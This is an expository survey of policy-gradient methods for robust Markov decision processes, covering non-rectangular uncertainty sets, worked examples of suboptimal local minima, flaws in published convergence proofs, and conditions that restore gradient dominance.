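There is a statistical reason to accept uncertainty sets that link states. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note that, for large samples, the smallest confidence regions around a maximum likelihood estimate are non-rectangular ellipsoids. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different set, which limits the total divergence of all states' probabilities from a reference, weighting each state by how often it occurs, so a larger error in one state leaves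 less room for error in the others.

Li and colleagues describe the environment by q parameters ξ and begin with the slope of the cost in the transition probabilities:

∂J/∂P(s′|s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) [c(s, a) + γV(s′)] / (1 − γ).

It mirrors the policy gradient theorem. Simply climbing this slope can end at a local maximum, as in the shipping example, so their first method adds noise. *Projected Langevin dynamics* repeats the update

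ξ ← nearest valid point to ξ + η∇J + √(2η/β) × Gaussian noise,

where η is the step size and β controls how much the noise matters. After many steps, the probability density of ξ is approximately proportional to exp(βJ). In the shipping example, the density at θ = 1 is e^(β/2) times the density at θ = 0, or about 148 times for β = 10. A larger β concentrates the samples more tightly around the worst environments. Li and colleagues proved that the expected cost of the final environment comes within any ε of the worst case, but the sufficient number of steps grows exponentially with a power of q. Some such growth is unavoidable for a method that covers all these sets, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms.

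Their second method contains no randomness. It uses the slope at the current environment to estimate the cost of every other environment in U, finds the one with the highest estimate, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops within 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) steps, and the environment it returns falls short of the worst case by at most

δ_d (2ε + δ_U).

Here δ_d is the largest ratio between the shares of time spent in the same state under two environments. The *degree of non-rectangularity* δ_U measures how much more the adversary could gain, to first order, if it could choose separately in each state. For an s-rectangular set, δ_U is 0, so the method finds the worst case to any accuracy. The guarantee can be very loose for other sets. For the owner who always runs the machine, δ_U is 0.36 and δ_d is 2.8, so the guarantee allows an error of about 1.0 even when ε is tiny. The true error is 0,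 because softer parts always raise this owner's cost and the method therefore ends at the softest alloy.

Any environment that either method finds gives a cost that the policy could incur, and that cost is a lower bound on the worst case. A safety guarantee requires an upper bound, which the enlarged rectangular set provides. For the owner who always runs the machine, the lower bound is 2.37 and the upper bound is 2.80.

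Li and colleagues compared the methods on a 5 × 5 grid with γ = 0.9, using a policy that moves in a random direction. One corner costs 10 per step, the opposite corner costs nothing, and every other cell costs 0.2. On rectangular sets the two methods agreed. On small ellipsoidal sets, the Langevin method found environments with higher costs, which suggests that the other method had stopped at local maxima. On 2 × 2 grids the difference reached 80%. For large ellipsoids the results matched again, because such a set includes almost every possible environment and is nearly rectangular. The Langevin method was also faster, despite its exponential bound:

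| Size of the ellipsoidal set | Langevin method | Deterministic method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 358 s | 499 s |
| 0.1 | 310 s | 851 s |
| 1 | 429 s | 949 s |
| 10 | 371 s | 1,950 s |

The Langevin runs had only 100 steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. Noise helped on this problem, but the runs don't show how far the environments they found were from the worst ones. The deterministic method has a clearer advantage on rectangular sets. With 400 states and 10 actions, it took 1,120 seconds on average, compared with 5,328 for an earlier projected gradient method, and the two methods' estimates differed by at most 2.5%.

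Li and colleagues also optimized the policy, using an *actor-critic* algorithm that combines evaluation with gradient descent. In each round, the critic searches for a nearly worst environment for the current policy, for example with the Langevin method, and the actor then takes one gradient step to lower the policy's cost in that environment. They bounded the number of rounds by a term of order 1/ε⁴, but the proof assumes a form of gradient dominance that Kitamura and colleagues refuted for general sets in 2026. The evaluation results do not depend on this assumption.

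The actor-critic algorithm was compared with an approximate method by Wiesemann and colleagues on a machine with eight operating conditions and two repair states, where the best policy for the true environment costs 5.98. Both methods built an ellipsoid using only a record of past operation. With 5 unknown parameters, their policies' costs in the true environment differed by at most 0.5%. With 25 unknown parameters and 500 observations, the actor-critic policies cost between 6.48 and 8.40, and the approximate method's policies between 13.44 and 19.29. With 5,000 observations, the ranges were 6.23 to 6.49 and 6.50 to 6.64. Because these are costs in the true environment and not worst-case costs, they are evidence that the policies are useful but don't show that the algorithm reached the robust minimum.

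### When the environments form a short list

If U is a finite list, we can evaluate a fixed policy without a search, whether or not U is rectangular. For each environment, we solve one system of linear equations for V, then we take the highest cost.

Checking every environment in U is practical only if U is a short list. In the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, U has finitely many corners, but there can be as many as n! of them. Checking only the corners can also miss the worst environment, because U contains the averages between them. In the example with four states in a row, the corners are a = 0 and a = 1, but the worst environment is near a = 0.66.

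Kitamura and colleagues proved that choosing a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard even when U is a finite list. Evaluating a given policy takes only polynomial time in that case, so the difficulty must come from something other than the search for the worst environment.

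## How the interaction of policy and environment creates suboptimal local minima

Two environments are enough to create a local minimum that is not global. Finding the worse of the two for a given policy is easy, so the hard part in the examples below is finding a better policy.

### One policy, two occupancy measures

A driver has two maps of a town and does not know which is correct. At the first junction she can turn left or right. One road leads straight home, and the other leads to a second junction, where she again turns left or right before reaching home. The road to the second junction is the left one on map L and the right one on map R.

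Suppose she tosses a fair coin before setting off, then turns left at every junction if it lands heads and right at every junction if it lands tails. If map L is correct, half of her trips reach the second junction, and she turns left on all of them. A stationary policy with the same occupancy measure turns left with probability 1/2 at the first junction and 1 at the second. If map R is correct, half of her trips again reach the second junction, but she turns right on all of them. The matching stationary policy now turns left with probability 1/2 at the first junction and 0 at the second, so no single stationary policy matches the coin toss on both maps.

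In a known environment, every average of occupancy measures belongs to some stationary policy, which is why the linear programme works. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this property *hidden convexity*, meaning that the problem becomes convex after a change of variables. But the change of variables depends on the environment, and *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out that computing it requires the transition probabilities. For problems with several functions, *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) therefore assumes that one transformation makes all of them convex, but two environments generally have no such shared transformation.

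We could instead treat the two occupancy measures, d₁ and d₂, as a pair of unknowns. Both must then come from the same policy, a condition that *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) writes as

d₁(s, a) / Σ_b d₁(s, b) = d₂(s, a) / Σ_b d₂(s, b) for every state s and action a.

These equations involve ratios of unknowns, and the pairs that satisfy them need not form a convex set. For example, the driver's coin toss gives the average of two valid pairs, one for always turning left and one for always turning right, but that average is not valid.

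The same work concludes that global convergence is unattainable while the environment remains uncertain. Nonconvexity alone does not prove this. The problem of the machine with the unknown alloy is also nonconvex. If we average the occupancy measures of always running the machine and always servicing it, the matching policy runs it on 50% of working days if the parts are hard, but on about 46% if they are soft. Yet the machine's worst-case cost has only one local minimum, so we need examples to show that bad local minima exist.

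### Two free routes with a toll between them

Now add a toll at the second junction, worth 1 when discounted to the start of the trip. On map L, the driver pays it if she turns right there, and on map R, if she turns left. So the only costly route on map L is left and then right, and the only costly route on map R is right and then left. If she turns left with probability x at the first junction and y at the second, her expected cost is

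x(1 − y) on map L, and (1 − x)y on map R.

Always turning left and always turning right both have zero cost on either map. Every other stationary policy has a positive worst-case cost. For example, turning left with probability 1/2 at each junction has a cost of 1/4 on both maps.

On either map alone, she could switch from always left to always right without ever paying the toll. On map L, she would change her choice at the first junction, after which she never reaches the second and can change her choice there without paying. On map R, she would change her choice at the second junction before the first, while she still never reaches the second. Each order avoids the toll on only one map. On the other, she would pay it on every trip between the two changes.

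Changing both choices gradually does not avoid the problem. Any continuous path from always left (x = y = 1) to always right (x = y = 0) passes through a policy with x + y = 1. The two costs there are x² and (1 − x)², so the larger is at least 1/4.

So far both policies are global minima. Suppose the left turn at the first junction also costs 0.1. Always turning right still costs 0, while always turning left costs 0.1. If a driver who always turns left lowers her probabilities of turning left by small amounts a and b at the two junctions, her cost changes by about

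b − 0.1a on map L, and 0.9a on map R.

At least one of these is positive unless a and b are both zero. Always turning left is therefore a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost, but not a global one.

The suboptimal local minimum disappears if the driver can remember a coin toss. If she turns right everywhere with probability t and left everywhere otherwise, her expected cost is 0.1(1 − t) on either map, which falls as t increases from zero. The same argument works in any robust problem. Suppose one policy has worst-case cost w and another has a lower worst-case cost w′. If she chooses the second with probability t at the start, and keeps to whichever policy she chose, her worst-case expected cost is at most (1 − t)w + tw′. In a known environment, some stationary policy does equally well without remembering the toss, but with two possible environments there may be no such policy.

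### A strict local minimum with three choices

Yan Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructed a robust problem with a strict suboptimal local minimum. A policy chooses action 0 or action 1, enters one of two rooms, and chooses again. The cost depends only on the two actions:

| | Then action 0 | Then action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 first | 1 | 0 |
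| Action 1 first | −1 | 1 |

In environment 1, action 0 leads to room 0 and action 1 to room 1. In environment 2, the rooms are swapped. The policy's second choice can depend on the room but not on its first action. Li excludes policies with memory because the space needed to store them can grow exponentially with the number of stages.

Let q be the probability of starting with action 1, and let a and b be the probabilities of choosing action 0 in rooms 0 and 1. The expected costs are

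(1 − q)a + q(1 − 2b) in environment 1,

(1 − q)b + q(1 − 2a) in environment 2.

For a fixed q, both costs are linear in a and b, so the larger of them is convex. Swapping a and b swaps the two costs and leaves the larger one unchanged. Replacing both a and b with their average therefore cannot raise the worst case, so we can look for the best second-stage choices among those with a = b. The two costs are then equal to q + (1 − 3q)a. This is lowest at a = 0 when q is below 1/3 and at a = 1 when q is above 1/3, so the lowest worst-case cost for a given q is

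min{q, 1 − 2q}.

The lowest cost over a and b for a given q is 0 at q = 0, rises to 1/3 at q = 1/3, and then falls to −1 at q = 1. At q = 0, the cost is the larger of a and b, which is smallest only when a = b = 0. The policy that starts with action 0 and always follows it with action 1 is therefore a strict local minimum with cost 0. The globally optimal policy starts with action 1 and follows it with action 0, for a cost of −1.

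If the environment were known, the room would reveal the first action. In environment 1, the policy could choose action 0 in room 1 and action 1 in room 0, giving a cost of −q, which falls as q rises. But the same policy has a cost of 1 in environment 2 for every q, because each room there follows the opposite first action.

Li contrasts this result with a fixed environment, where gradient dominance rules out suboptimal local minima. But gradient dominance requires a starting distribution that covers every state, and the process here always starts in the same state. At q = 0, the process visits only one room in each environment, so the choice in the other room does not affect the cost. Each environment by itself therefore also has a suboptimal local minimum at this policy, although not a strict one.

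To check that poor coverage isn't the real cause, suppose that 10% of runs start in the two rooms, split equally. The policy with q = a = b = 0 now costs 0.05 in both environments. In environment 1, raising b lowers the cost by 0.1 per unit, while in environment 2 it raises the cost by 0.95 per unit. Raising a has the opposite effects, and raising q raises both costs. For small changes, the worst-case cost therefore rises by about

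0.9q + max{0.95a − 0.1b, 0.95b − 0.1a},

which is at least 0.9q + 0.425(a + b). Each environment now offers an improving change, but the worst case still has a strict local minimum. The policy that starts with action 1 and follows it with action 0 in both rooms costs −0.9.

### A river that may flow either way

An example by Kitamura and colleagues also covers every starting state and needs choices in only two states. One can picture it as an autopilot for a boat that travels between two towns, A and B, on a river. The autopilot detects which town the boat is in, but its designer doesn't know which way the river flows.

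In each town, the boat can drift or motor upstream. Drifting takes it to the downstream town, or keeps it there. If the boat is already in the upstream town, motoring keeps it there. Otherwise, the boat spends a day in a lock, at a cost of 1, and then reaches the upstream town. The boat starts in each town with probability 0.45 and in the lock with probability 0.1. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The two environments differ only in which town is downstream.

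| Policy | A is downstream | B is downstream | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drift | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always motor | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Drift in A, motor in B | 0.10 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Motor in A, drift in B | 3.21 | 0.10 | 3.21 |

A boat that always drifts pays only if it starts in the lock, and no policy can avoid that payment. A boat that always motors also pays if it starts downstream, for a total of 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. A boat that motors from the downstream town and drifts from the upstream one keeps circling and pays for the lock every three days.

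Suppose the autopilot always motors, and the designer considers letting the boat drift with small probabilities x in A and y in B. If A is downstream, drifting there for a day only delays the lock fee, which reduces the discounted cost from 0.9 to 0.81. The expected discounted number of days the boat spends in A is just 0.45, so the saving is 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 per unit of x. Drifting in B takes the boat downstream, and it must then pay 0.81 to return. The boat spends 9.045 discounted days there, so the extra cost is 9.045 × 0.81 ≈ 7.33 per unit of y. With f₁ = −0.0405 and f₂ = 7.33, the cost changes by about

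f₁x + f₂y if A is downstream, and f₂x + f₁y if B is downstream.

Always motoring costs the same in both environments, so the change in the worst-case cost is the larger of the two:

max{f₁x + f₂y, f₂x + f₁y} ≥ (f₁ + f₂)(x + y)/2 ≈ 3.64(x + y).

The inequality holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their average. Probabilities can't be negative, so x + y is positive for any change. Always motoring is therefore a strict local minimum, although always drifting costs about a fifth as much.

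The policy can be improved for either environment alone. If A is downstream, the cost falls when x is more than 181 times y. If B is downstream, it falls when y is more than 181 times x. No change satisfies both conditions. Kitamura and colleagues attribute the failure to such a conflict between the directions that improve the policy in different worst environments. They also prove that subgradient descent with small enough steps stays near this policy if it starts there.

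The always-drift policy is good because the boat settles in the downstream town, whichever one it is. But the policy works only if drifting is likely in both towns. If the designer raises both drift probabilities together, the worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to a peak of about 1.94, at a drift probability near 0.47, before it falls to 0.10. At intermediate probabilities, the boat repeatedly incurs the cost of going upstream and then drifts back.

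### The same trap without an adversary

When the starting distribution covers every state and the list of environments is finite, a suboptimal local minimum can only occur where several environments tie for the highest cost. If only one environment P is worst for a policy, the worst-case cost of every nearby policy is its cost in P. Gradient dominance then implies that some small change to the policy lowers this cost, unless the policy is already optimal in P. In that case, no other policy has a lower worst-case cost, because every other policy's cost in P is at least as high.

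At a tie, weighted averages explain what can go wrong. Give each tied environment Pᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and let

W(π) = Σ wᵢ J(π, Pᵢ).

W is the expected cost when the environment is drawn at random with known probabilities and the policy cannot observe the draw. W never exceeds the worst-case cost, and the two are equal at the tie. So if the tied policy is a local minimum of W, it is also a local minimum of the worst-case cost. In the other direction, if no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement in the worst-case cost, then for some choice of weights, no small change gives a first-order improvement in W either.

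If the boat's two directions of flow are weighted equally, drifting a little in either town raises the average cost by about 3.64 per unit of probability. Always motoring is therefore a local minimum even for a designer who knows that both directions are equally likely and only wants a low expected cost. The driver with two equally likely maps has the same problem. Both examples need a policy that must act the same way in different environments, but they don't need an adversary.

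When only the costs are uncertain, the average of two cost tables is another cost table with the same transition probabilities, so W is the cost of an ordinary Markov decision process. This also shows why uncertain costs alone create no bad local minima when the starting distribution covers every state.

When the transition probabilities differ, averaging them does not give the average cost. If we ignore the 0.1 charge and average the driver's two maps, either turn at the first junction leads to the second half the time, and either turn there incurs the toll half the time, so every policy would cost 1/4. But her actual average cost over the two maps is [x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y]/2, which ranges from 0 to 1/2.

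The average problem is a special case of a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which a policy sees only part of the state. Here the full state is the environment together with the ordinary state, and the policy sees only the ordinary state. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) studied policies that choose actions from the current observation alone, and noted that earlier work had found suboptimal local optima in such problems.

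They also showed how hidden information complicates the cost function. The expected reward, as a function of the action probabilities chosen for one observation, is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of full states that can produce that observation. The degree is at most 1 with one known environment, but it can be as high as k with k environments that the policy cannot tell apart.

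*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization* has the same difficulty when it optimises against a probability distribution over environments, estimated from data. For a fixed distribution, its convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point. A separate result gives global convergence as data accumulate and the distribution concentrates on the true environment, so the problem approaches one with known dynamics.

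A similar result holds outside decision processes for *invex* functions, which are functions whose stationary points are all global minima. *Revisiting Invex Functions* (2025) notes that the sum of two invex functions need not be invex. The sum is invex if both functions have the same *kernel*, a rule that assigns a direction to each pair of points and relates the slope at one point to the difference in value between them. In a known environment with full coverage, moving towards the occupancy measure of a better policy gives an improving direction, but the same move in occupancy measures requires a different change of policy in another environment.

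The maximum cost over environments can have bad local minima even when each environment's cost has none. This can't happen when the costs are convex, because moving in a straight line towards a point with a lower maximum lowers every cost that is tied for the maximum.

### Problems with a choice in only one state

The example of the machine with the unknown alloy has no suboptimal local minima, because the owner has a choice only while the machine is working. Having a choice in only one state rules out such minima for any closed uncertainty set.

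The reason is a formula that Müller and Montúfar give for two policies that differ in a single state. If we change the action probabilities from those of the old policy to those of the new one, then after a fraction t of the change the value function is

V₀ + c(t)(V₁ − V₀),

where V₀ and V₁ are the old and new value functions, and c(t) rises steadily from 0 to 1. The cost in any fixed environment therefore moves from its old value to its new one without passing above or below both.

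Suppose the old policy has worst-case cost w and the new one has a lower worst-case cost. In every environment, the new policy's cost is below w and the old policy's cost is at most w. For any positive t, the cost in every environment is then below w, and so is the worst-case cost. The old policy is therefore not a local minimum. The proof doesn't require a rectangular set or a starting distribution that covers every state.

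The best policy in such a problem may still lie where two curved cost functions are equal. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1, and γ = 1/2. Its best stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. Irrational probabilities like this are never needed when the environment is known.

With choices in two states, the cost in a single environment can rise and then fall along the straight line between two policies, as it does for the driver and the boat.

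## Descending on the worst-case cost: what the convergence proofs showed and where they failed

The boat that always motors upstream is at a bad local minimum, which contradicts two published convergence theorems. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) claimed that gradient descent on the worst-case cost reaches the robust minimum for every compact (closed and bounded) uncertainty set, as long as the starting distribution covers every state and another routine supplies a nearly worst environment at each step. Kitamura and a different group of coauthors made a similar claim in a 2025 paper on robust problems with constraints. The argument is that descent approaches a stationary point and that every stationary point is globally optimal. The first part is correct, but the second is false for general uncertainty sets.

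### The double-loop method

Write Φ(π) for the worst-case cost of π. The method of Wang and colleagues, *Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient* (DRPG), starts from any policy π₀ and a tolerance ε₀. Each round t has three steps:

1. The inner loop finds an environment Pₜ in which πₜ costs within εₜ of its worst case.
2. The outer loop treats Pₜ as the true environment and takes one projected gradient step of size α.
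3. The tolerance shrinks by at least the factor γ.

After T rounds, DRPG returns the policy with the lowest recorded cost J(πₜ, Pₜ). The shrinking tolerance saves work because a rough estimate of the worst environment is enough in early rounds. It also keeps the sum of the tolerances below ε₀/(1 − γ), so the errors can't build up over a long run.

For rectangular sets, the inner loop can use dynamic programming, which needs only about one more sweep each round to meet the shrinking tolerance. Wang and colleagues also proved that gradient ascent on the transition probabilities works for convex s-rectangular sets. The bound on its number of steps is proportional to 1/εₜ², so it grows by 23% every round when γ = 0.9. *Single-loop* methods avoid the inner search by updating the policy and the environment in turn.

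Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems, a standard family of randomly generated decision processes. They used three problem sizes with sa-rectangular sets and two with s-rectangular sets, and ran 200 rounds on 50 random instances of each. The cost approached the exact robust minimum, which they computed by dynamic programming. They also tested DRPG on an inventory problem with eight stock levels, three order sizes and γ = 0.95. The adversary distorts the estimated transition probabilities through a few parameters. All the states share two of these parameters, so the set is not rectangular. DRPG's policies had a much lower worst-case cost than an ordinary policy gradient method's, but the comparison did not include the exact minimum.

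These experiments were unlikely to expose an error in the theorem. They compared DRPG with the exact minimum only on rectangular sets. When the set linked the states, they compared it only with a method that ignored uncertainty.

In a longer paper, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the projected gradient step with policy mirror descent, which updates the policy in each state using Q(s, a). They claimed that the new method, DRPMD, needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, instead of 1/ε⁴ for DRPG, again for every compact set. The theorem requires the step size to grow by at least a factor of M/(1 − γ) per round, where M is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of the share of time a policy spends in a state to that state's starting probability.

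### Why descent approaches a stationary point

The worst-case cost Φ has kinks where the worst environment changes, so it doesn't have a gradient everywhere. By *Danskin's theorem*, if only one environment is worst for π, the gradient of Φ is the gradient of J in that environment. If several tie, the subgradients of Φ are all the weighted averages of the gradients of J in those environments. DRPG therefore follows a subgradient whenever its inner loop finds a worst environment exactly.

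A function f is *weakly convex* if adding a large enough multiple of the squared length, (ω/2)‖x‖², makes it convex. Its graph can have hills and V-shaped kinks, but no kinks shaped like an upside-down V. The worst-case cost Φ is weakly convex because the gradient of J changes at a limited rate in every environment. With ω = 2A/(1 − γ)³, where A is the number of actions, J(π, P) + (ω/2)‖π‖² is convex in π for each P. The maximum of these convex functions over P is Φ(π) + (ω/2)‖π‖², which is therefore also convex.

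Kinks also make it hard to tell how close a run is to a stationary point. The function |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.1 and at x = 0.0001, so the slope gives no sign that the minimum is near. The *Moreau envelope* is a smoothed version of the function that solves this problem:

M(π) = the minimum over π′ of Φ(π′) + ω‖π − π′‖².

Let π̃ be the policy that attains this minimum, called the *proximal point* of π. The gradient of the envelope is ∇M(π) = 2ω(π − π̃). If this gradient is small, π is close to π̃, and π̃ is nearly stationary for Φ itself. For the function |x| with ω = 1/2, the envelope is x²/2 near zero, so its slope is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and shrinks as x approaches zero.

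The convergence proof tracks the envelope from one round to the next. Since π̃ₜ is one of the candidates in the minimum that defines M(πₜ₊₁), that minimum is at most Φ(π̃ₜ) + ω‖πₜ₊₁ − π̃ₜ‖². Moving to the nearest valid policy never takes the new policy further from π̃ₜ. Weak convexity then ensures that the step points towards π̃ₜ strongly enough to give

M(πₜ₊₁) ≤ M(πₜ) − (α/2)‖∇M(πₜ)‖² + 2ωαεₜ + ωα²L²,

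where L bounds the length of the gradients of J. If we add this up over T rounds and divide by αT/2, the average of ‖∇M‖² is at most a term of order 1/(αT), a term of order α, and a term for the tolerances that shrinks like 1/T. The choice α = 1/√T makes the first two equally small, of order 1/√T. In some round, the length of the gradient is therefore at most of order T^(−1/4).

For exact subgradients, Kitamura and colleagues give the constant:

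smallest ‖∇M(πₜ)‖ ≤ T^(−1/4) × √(4/(1 − γ) + 4A²/(1 − γ)⁷).

With two actions and γ = 0.9, the constant is about 12,600. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof uses only smoothness and the size of the gradients, so it holds for every compact set. It also applies to the boat, where the stationary point may be the policy of always motoring.

### The step from stationary to optimal

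In a known environment, gradient dominance completes the proof. One can apply it to each worst environment separately. Let P₁, …, Pₖ be the environments that tie for worst at π̃, with weights wᵢ whose average gradient ξ = Σ wᵢ∇J(π̃, Pᵢ) is nearly stationary. Then, for some constant C,

Φ(π̃) − min Φ ≤ C × Σᵢ wᵢ × [the largest first-order improvement from π̃ in Pᵢ].

This is correct, but each term allows a different change of policy. Stationarity limits only what a single change can achieve under the average gradient. For the boat that always motors, the largest improvement is 0.0405 in each environment taken separately, so the average is also 0.0405, but the largest improvement under the equally weighted average gradient is 0.

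The 2023 proof tries to merge the terms with a reversed inequality. It writes each improvement as the product of a change of policy, π′ᵢ − π̃, and the negative gradient, −∇J(π̃, Pᵢ). It then replaces every entry of the change with b, the largest entry in any of the changes, and treats the result as an upper bound. But costs are non-negative, so −∇J has no positive entries, and replacing the entries of the change with larger ones gives a lower bound instead. As Kitamura and colleagues point out, the proof therefore bounds a non-negative excess cost from above by a number that is never positive. For the boat that always motors, the excess cost is 0.405. In the average gradient, the entries for the two towns alone add up to 8.1, so the proof's upper bound on 0.405 would be a positive constant times −8.1 or less.

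The 2025 proof failed at the same point for a different reason. It correctly bounded the excess cost by a constant times the smallest improvement over the gradients of the worst environments. Dominance needs the smallest improvement over all weighted averages of those gradients, which can be lower. The proof equated the two using Sion's minimax theorem, but the theorem requires both variables to range over convex sets, and a set of separate gradients is not convex. For example, let x be anywhere between −1 and 1. If y must be −1 or 1, the maximum of xy over x is 1 either way. If y can also take the values in between, y = 0 lowers the maximum to 0. In the boat example, the smallest improvement is 0.0405 over the two gradients and 0 over their weighted averages.

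An erratum to the 2025 paper acknowledged the errors in both proofs but did not say whether the theorem was false. Li noted that his strict local minimum rules out gradient dominance in general, although the process in his example always starts in the same state. In the boat example, the starting distribution covers every state, so the example refutes the theorem under the assumptions the two papers made.

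### What descent does near the bad policy

Kitamura and colleagues proved that if exact subgradient descent starts at the policy of always motoring with a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η. Let x and y again be the probabilities of drifting in A and in B. At the start, both directions of flow are equally bad. Suppose descent uses the gradient for the case where A is downstream. It raises x to about 0.02η and leaves y at 0. The boat now sometimes drifts in A and never in B, so the worst case has B downstream. Drifting in A then has a very high cost, and the next step sets x back to 0 and raises y to about 0.02η. The worst case then has A downstream, and the cycle repeats. With η = 0.01, the drift probabilities never get much above 0.0002.

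Other starting points can lead to the good policy. Along the line where the two towns have equal drift probabilities, the worst-case cost peaks at a probability near 0.47. A run with small steps that starts at 0.5 in both towns follows this line to always drifting, while one that starts at 0.45 goes back to always motoring. Someone who started every run at 0.5 would not notice the problem here.

Larger steps don't necessarily help, and the same example contradicts the theorem for DRPMD. For the boat, the theorem requires the step size to grow about 32-fold each round. Suppose the method measures distance between policies by the squared Euclidean distance, always finds an exactly worst environment, and starts with a step size of 25. Every step is then large enough to move all the probability to the action with the lower Q(s, a):

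| Round | Policy | Cost if A is downstream | Cost if B is downstream | Environment used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always motor | 0.505 | 0.505 | A downstream |
| 1 | Drift in A, motor in B | 0.10 | 3.21 | B downstream |
| 2 | Motor in A, drift in B | 3.21 | 0.10 | A downstream |
| 3 | Drift in A, motor in B | 0.10 | 3.21 | B downstream |

From round 1 on, the method alternates between two policies. Each is optimal for the environment that was worst in the previous round and as bad as possible in the other environment. The method never finds a better policy than the one it started with, so after 10,000 rounds the true excess cost is still 0.405, even though the theorem's bound is 0.06. Growing steps made policy mirror descent much faster in a known environment because every improvement stayed in place, but here each step undoes the one before.

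### Two conditions that restore dominance

Kitamura and colleagues also found two conditions under which every stationary point is a global minimum. They allow the costs to be uncertain along with the transition probabilities, so the adversary picks a *model*, meaning a cost table and an environment together. Extend G(π), the largest first-order improvement, to kinks by taking the subgradient for which it is smallest. *Subgradient dominance* then means that

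Φ(π) − min Φ ≤ D × G(π)

for some constant D. If the starting distribution covers every state, this holds with D = 1/((1 − γ) min μ), the same constant as in a known environment, whenever one of these is true:

- For every policy, all the worst models have the same transition probabilities.
- For every policy, one of the worst models has a Q(s, a) at least as high as the others' for every state-action pair. Kitamura and colleagues call this a *robust action-value function*.

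Both proofs start with the subgradient that gives G(π), written as an average of the gradients of worst models 1 to k with weights wᵢ. Let Aᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s, a) be the saving in model i from taking action a once. The robust optimum π⋆ costs at most Φ(π⋆) in every model, so by the performance difference lemma,

Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ dᵢ⋆(s) Σₐ π⋆(a|s) Aᵢ(s, a) for every i,

where dᵢ⋆ gives the time shares of π⋆ in model i. The same bound holds for any weighted average over the models.

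Under the first condition, the time shares are the same in every model, so we can average the savings with the weights wᵢ and then choose the action in each state that is best on this average. This gives one policy change for all the models. Replacing the time shares of π⋆ with those of π introduces a factor of at most 1/((1 − γ) min μ), as in a known environment, and leaves G(π).

The second condition lets the time shares differ but ensures that a single policy change can lower the cost in all the worst models. Let Q_max be the highest of the Q functions. Its model also has the highest value in every state, so, as with rectangular sets, all the worst models must have the same value in each state. A higher Q then means a smaller saving, so an action that lowers the cost under Q_max lowers it at least as much in every other worst model. Choosing the best action for Q_max in each state is therefore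 an improvement in all of them. The boat satisfies neither condition at the policy of always motoring. Two environments are worst there, and the value of being in A is 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, while these values are swapped for B.

The first condition covers problems with known dynamics and uncertain costs, and the second covers sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. In an r-rectangular set,

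Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) Σ wᵢ(s′)V(s′), with the inner sum over the next states s′,

where the wᵢ are now the uncertain factors. One worst environment picks every factor to make its inner sum as large as possible. The other worst environments have the same V, so their inner sums are no larger, and because the φᵢ are non-negative, neither is their Q. Adding a penalty that makes the adversary's best choice unique satisfies both conditions.

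Neither condition implies the other. If one of two actions costs 1 and the owner doesn't know which, the first condition holds because the dynamics are known. But when the policy chooses both actions with equal probability, the second condition fails because each cost table gives a higher Q to a different action. If all costs are zero, the second condition holds because Q is zero in every environment, even though every environment is a worst case.

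Under either condition, combining dominance with the T^(−1/4) rate shows that descent gets within ε of the robust minimum in a number of updates of order

A⁴S² / (ε⁴ (min μ)⁴ (1 − γ)¹⁸),

where S is the number of states. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a smallest starting probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10³⁰ updates with constants included. Projected gradient descent in a known environment of the same size had a bound of 51 billion. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the ε⁻⁴ rate can be improved.

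When U is a finite list of environments and the costs are known, the first condition holds only in a trivial case. Li proved that if the worst environment is unique for every policy, it must be the same one for all of them, so the robust problem is just an ordinary Markov decision process. For each environment on the list, the policies for which it is strictly the worst form an open set, because a small enough change of policy never changes which environment is worst. These sets don't overlap, and together they contain every policy. Since we can move continuously from any policy to any other, only one of the sets can be non-empty. If U is infinite, the condition can hold in nontrivial cases, but Li notes that it is then hard to check without dynamic programming equations.

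### Sets that are rectangular by state

The two conditions do not cover s-rectangular sets in general. Dynamic programming solves these problems efficiently, but Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether descent does too. They conjecture that dominance holds. In their example, the process starts in a state with two actions. One action keeps it there at no cost, and the other sends it to a state that costs 1 per step forever. The adversary decides which action does which. If the policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, both environments give the worst-case cost and neither has the higher Q for both actions, so both conditions fail. Dominance still holds, with constant 1. For γ = 0.9, the worst-case cost falls steadily from 9 at either pure policy to 8.18 at probability 1/2. But the policy has a choice in only one state, which rules out bad local minima for any closed set, so the example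 is weak evidence for the conjecture. The s-rectangular Garnet runs are somewhat better evidence, since those problems had choices in many states.

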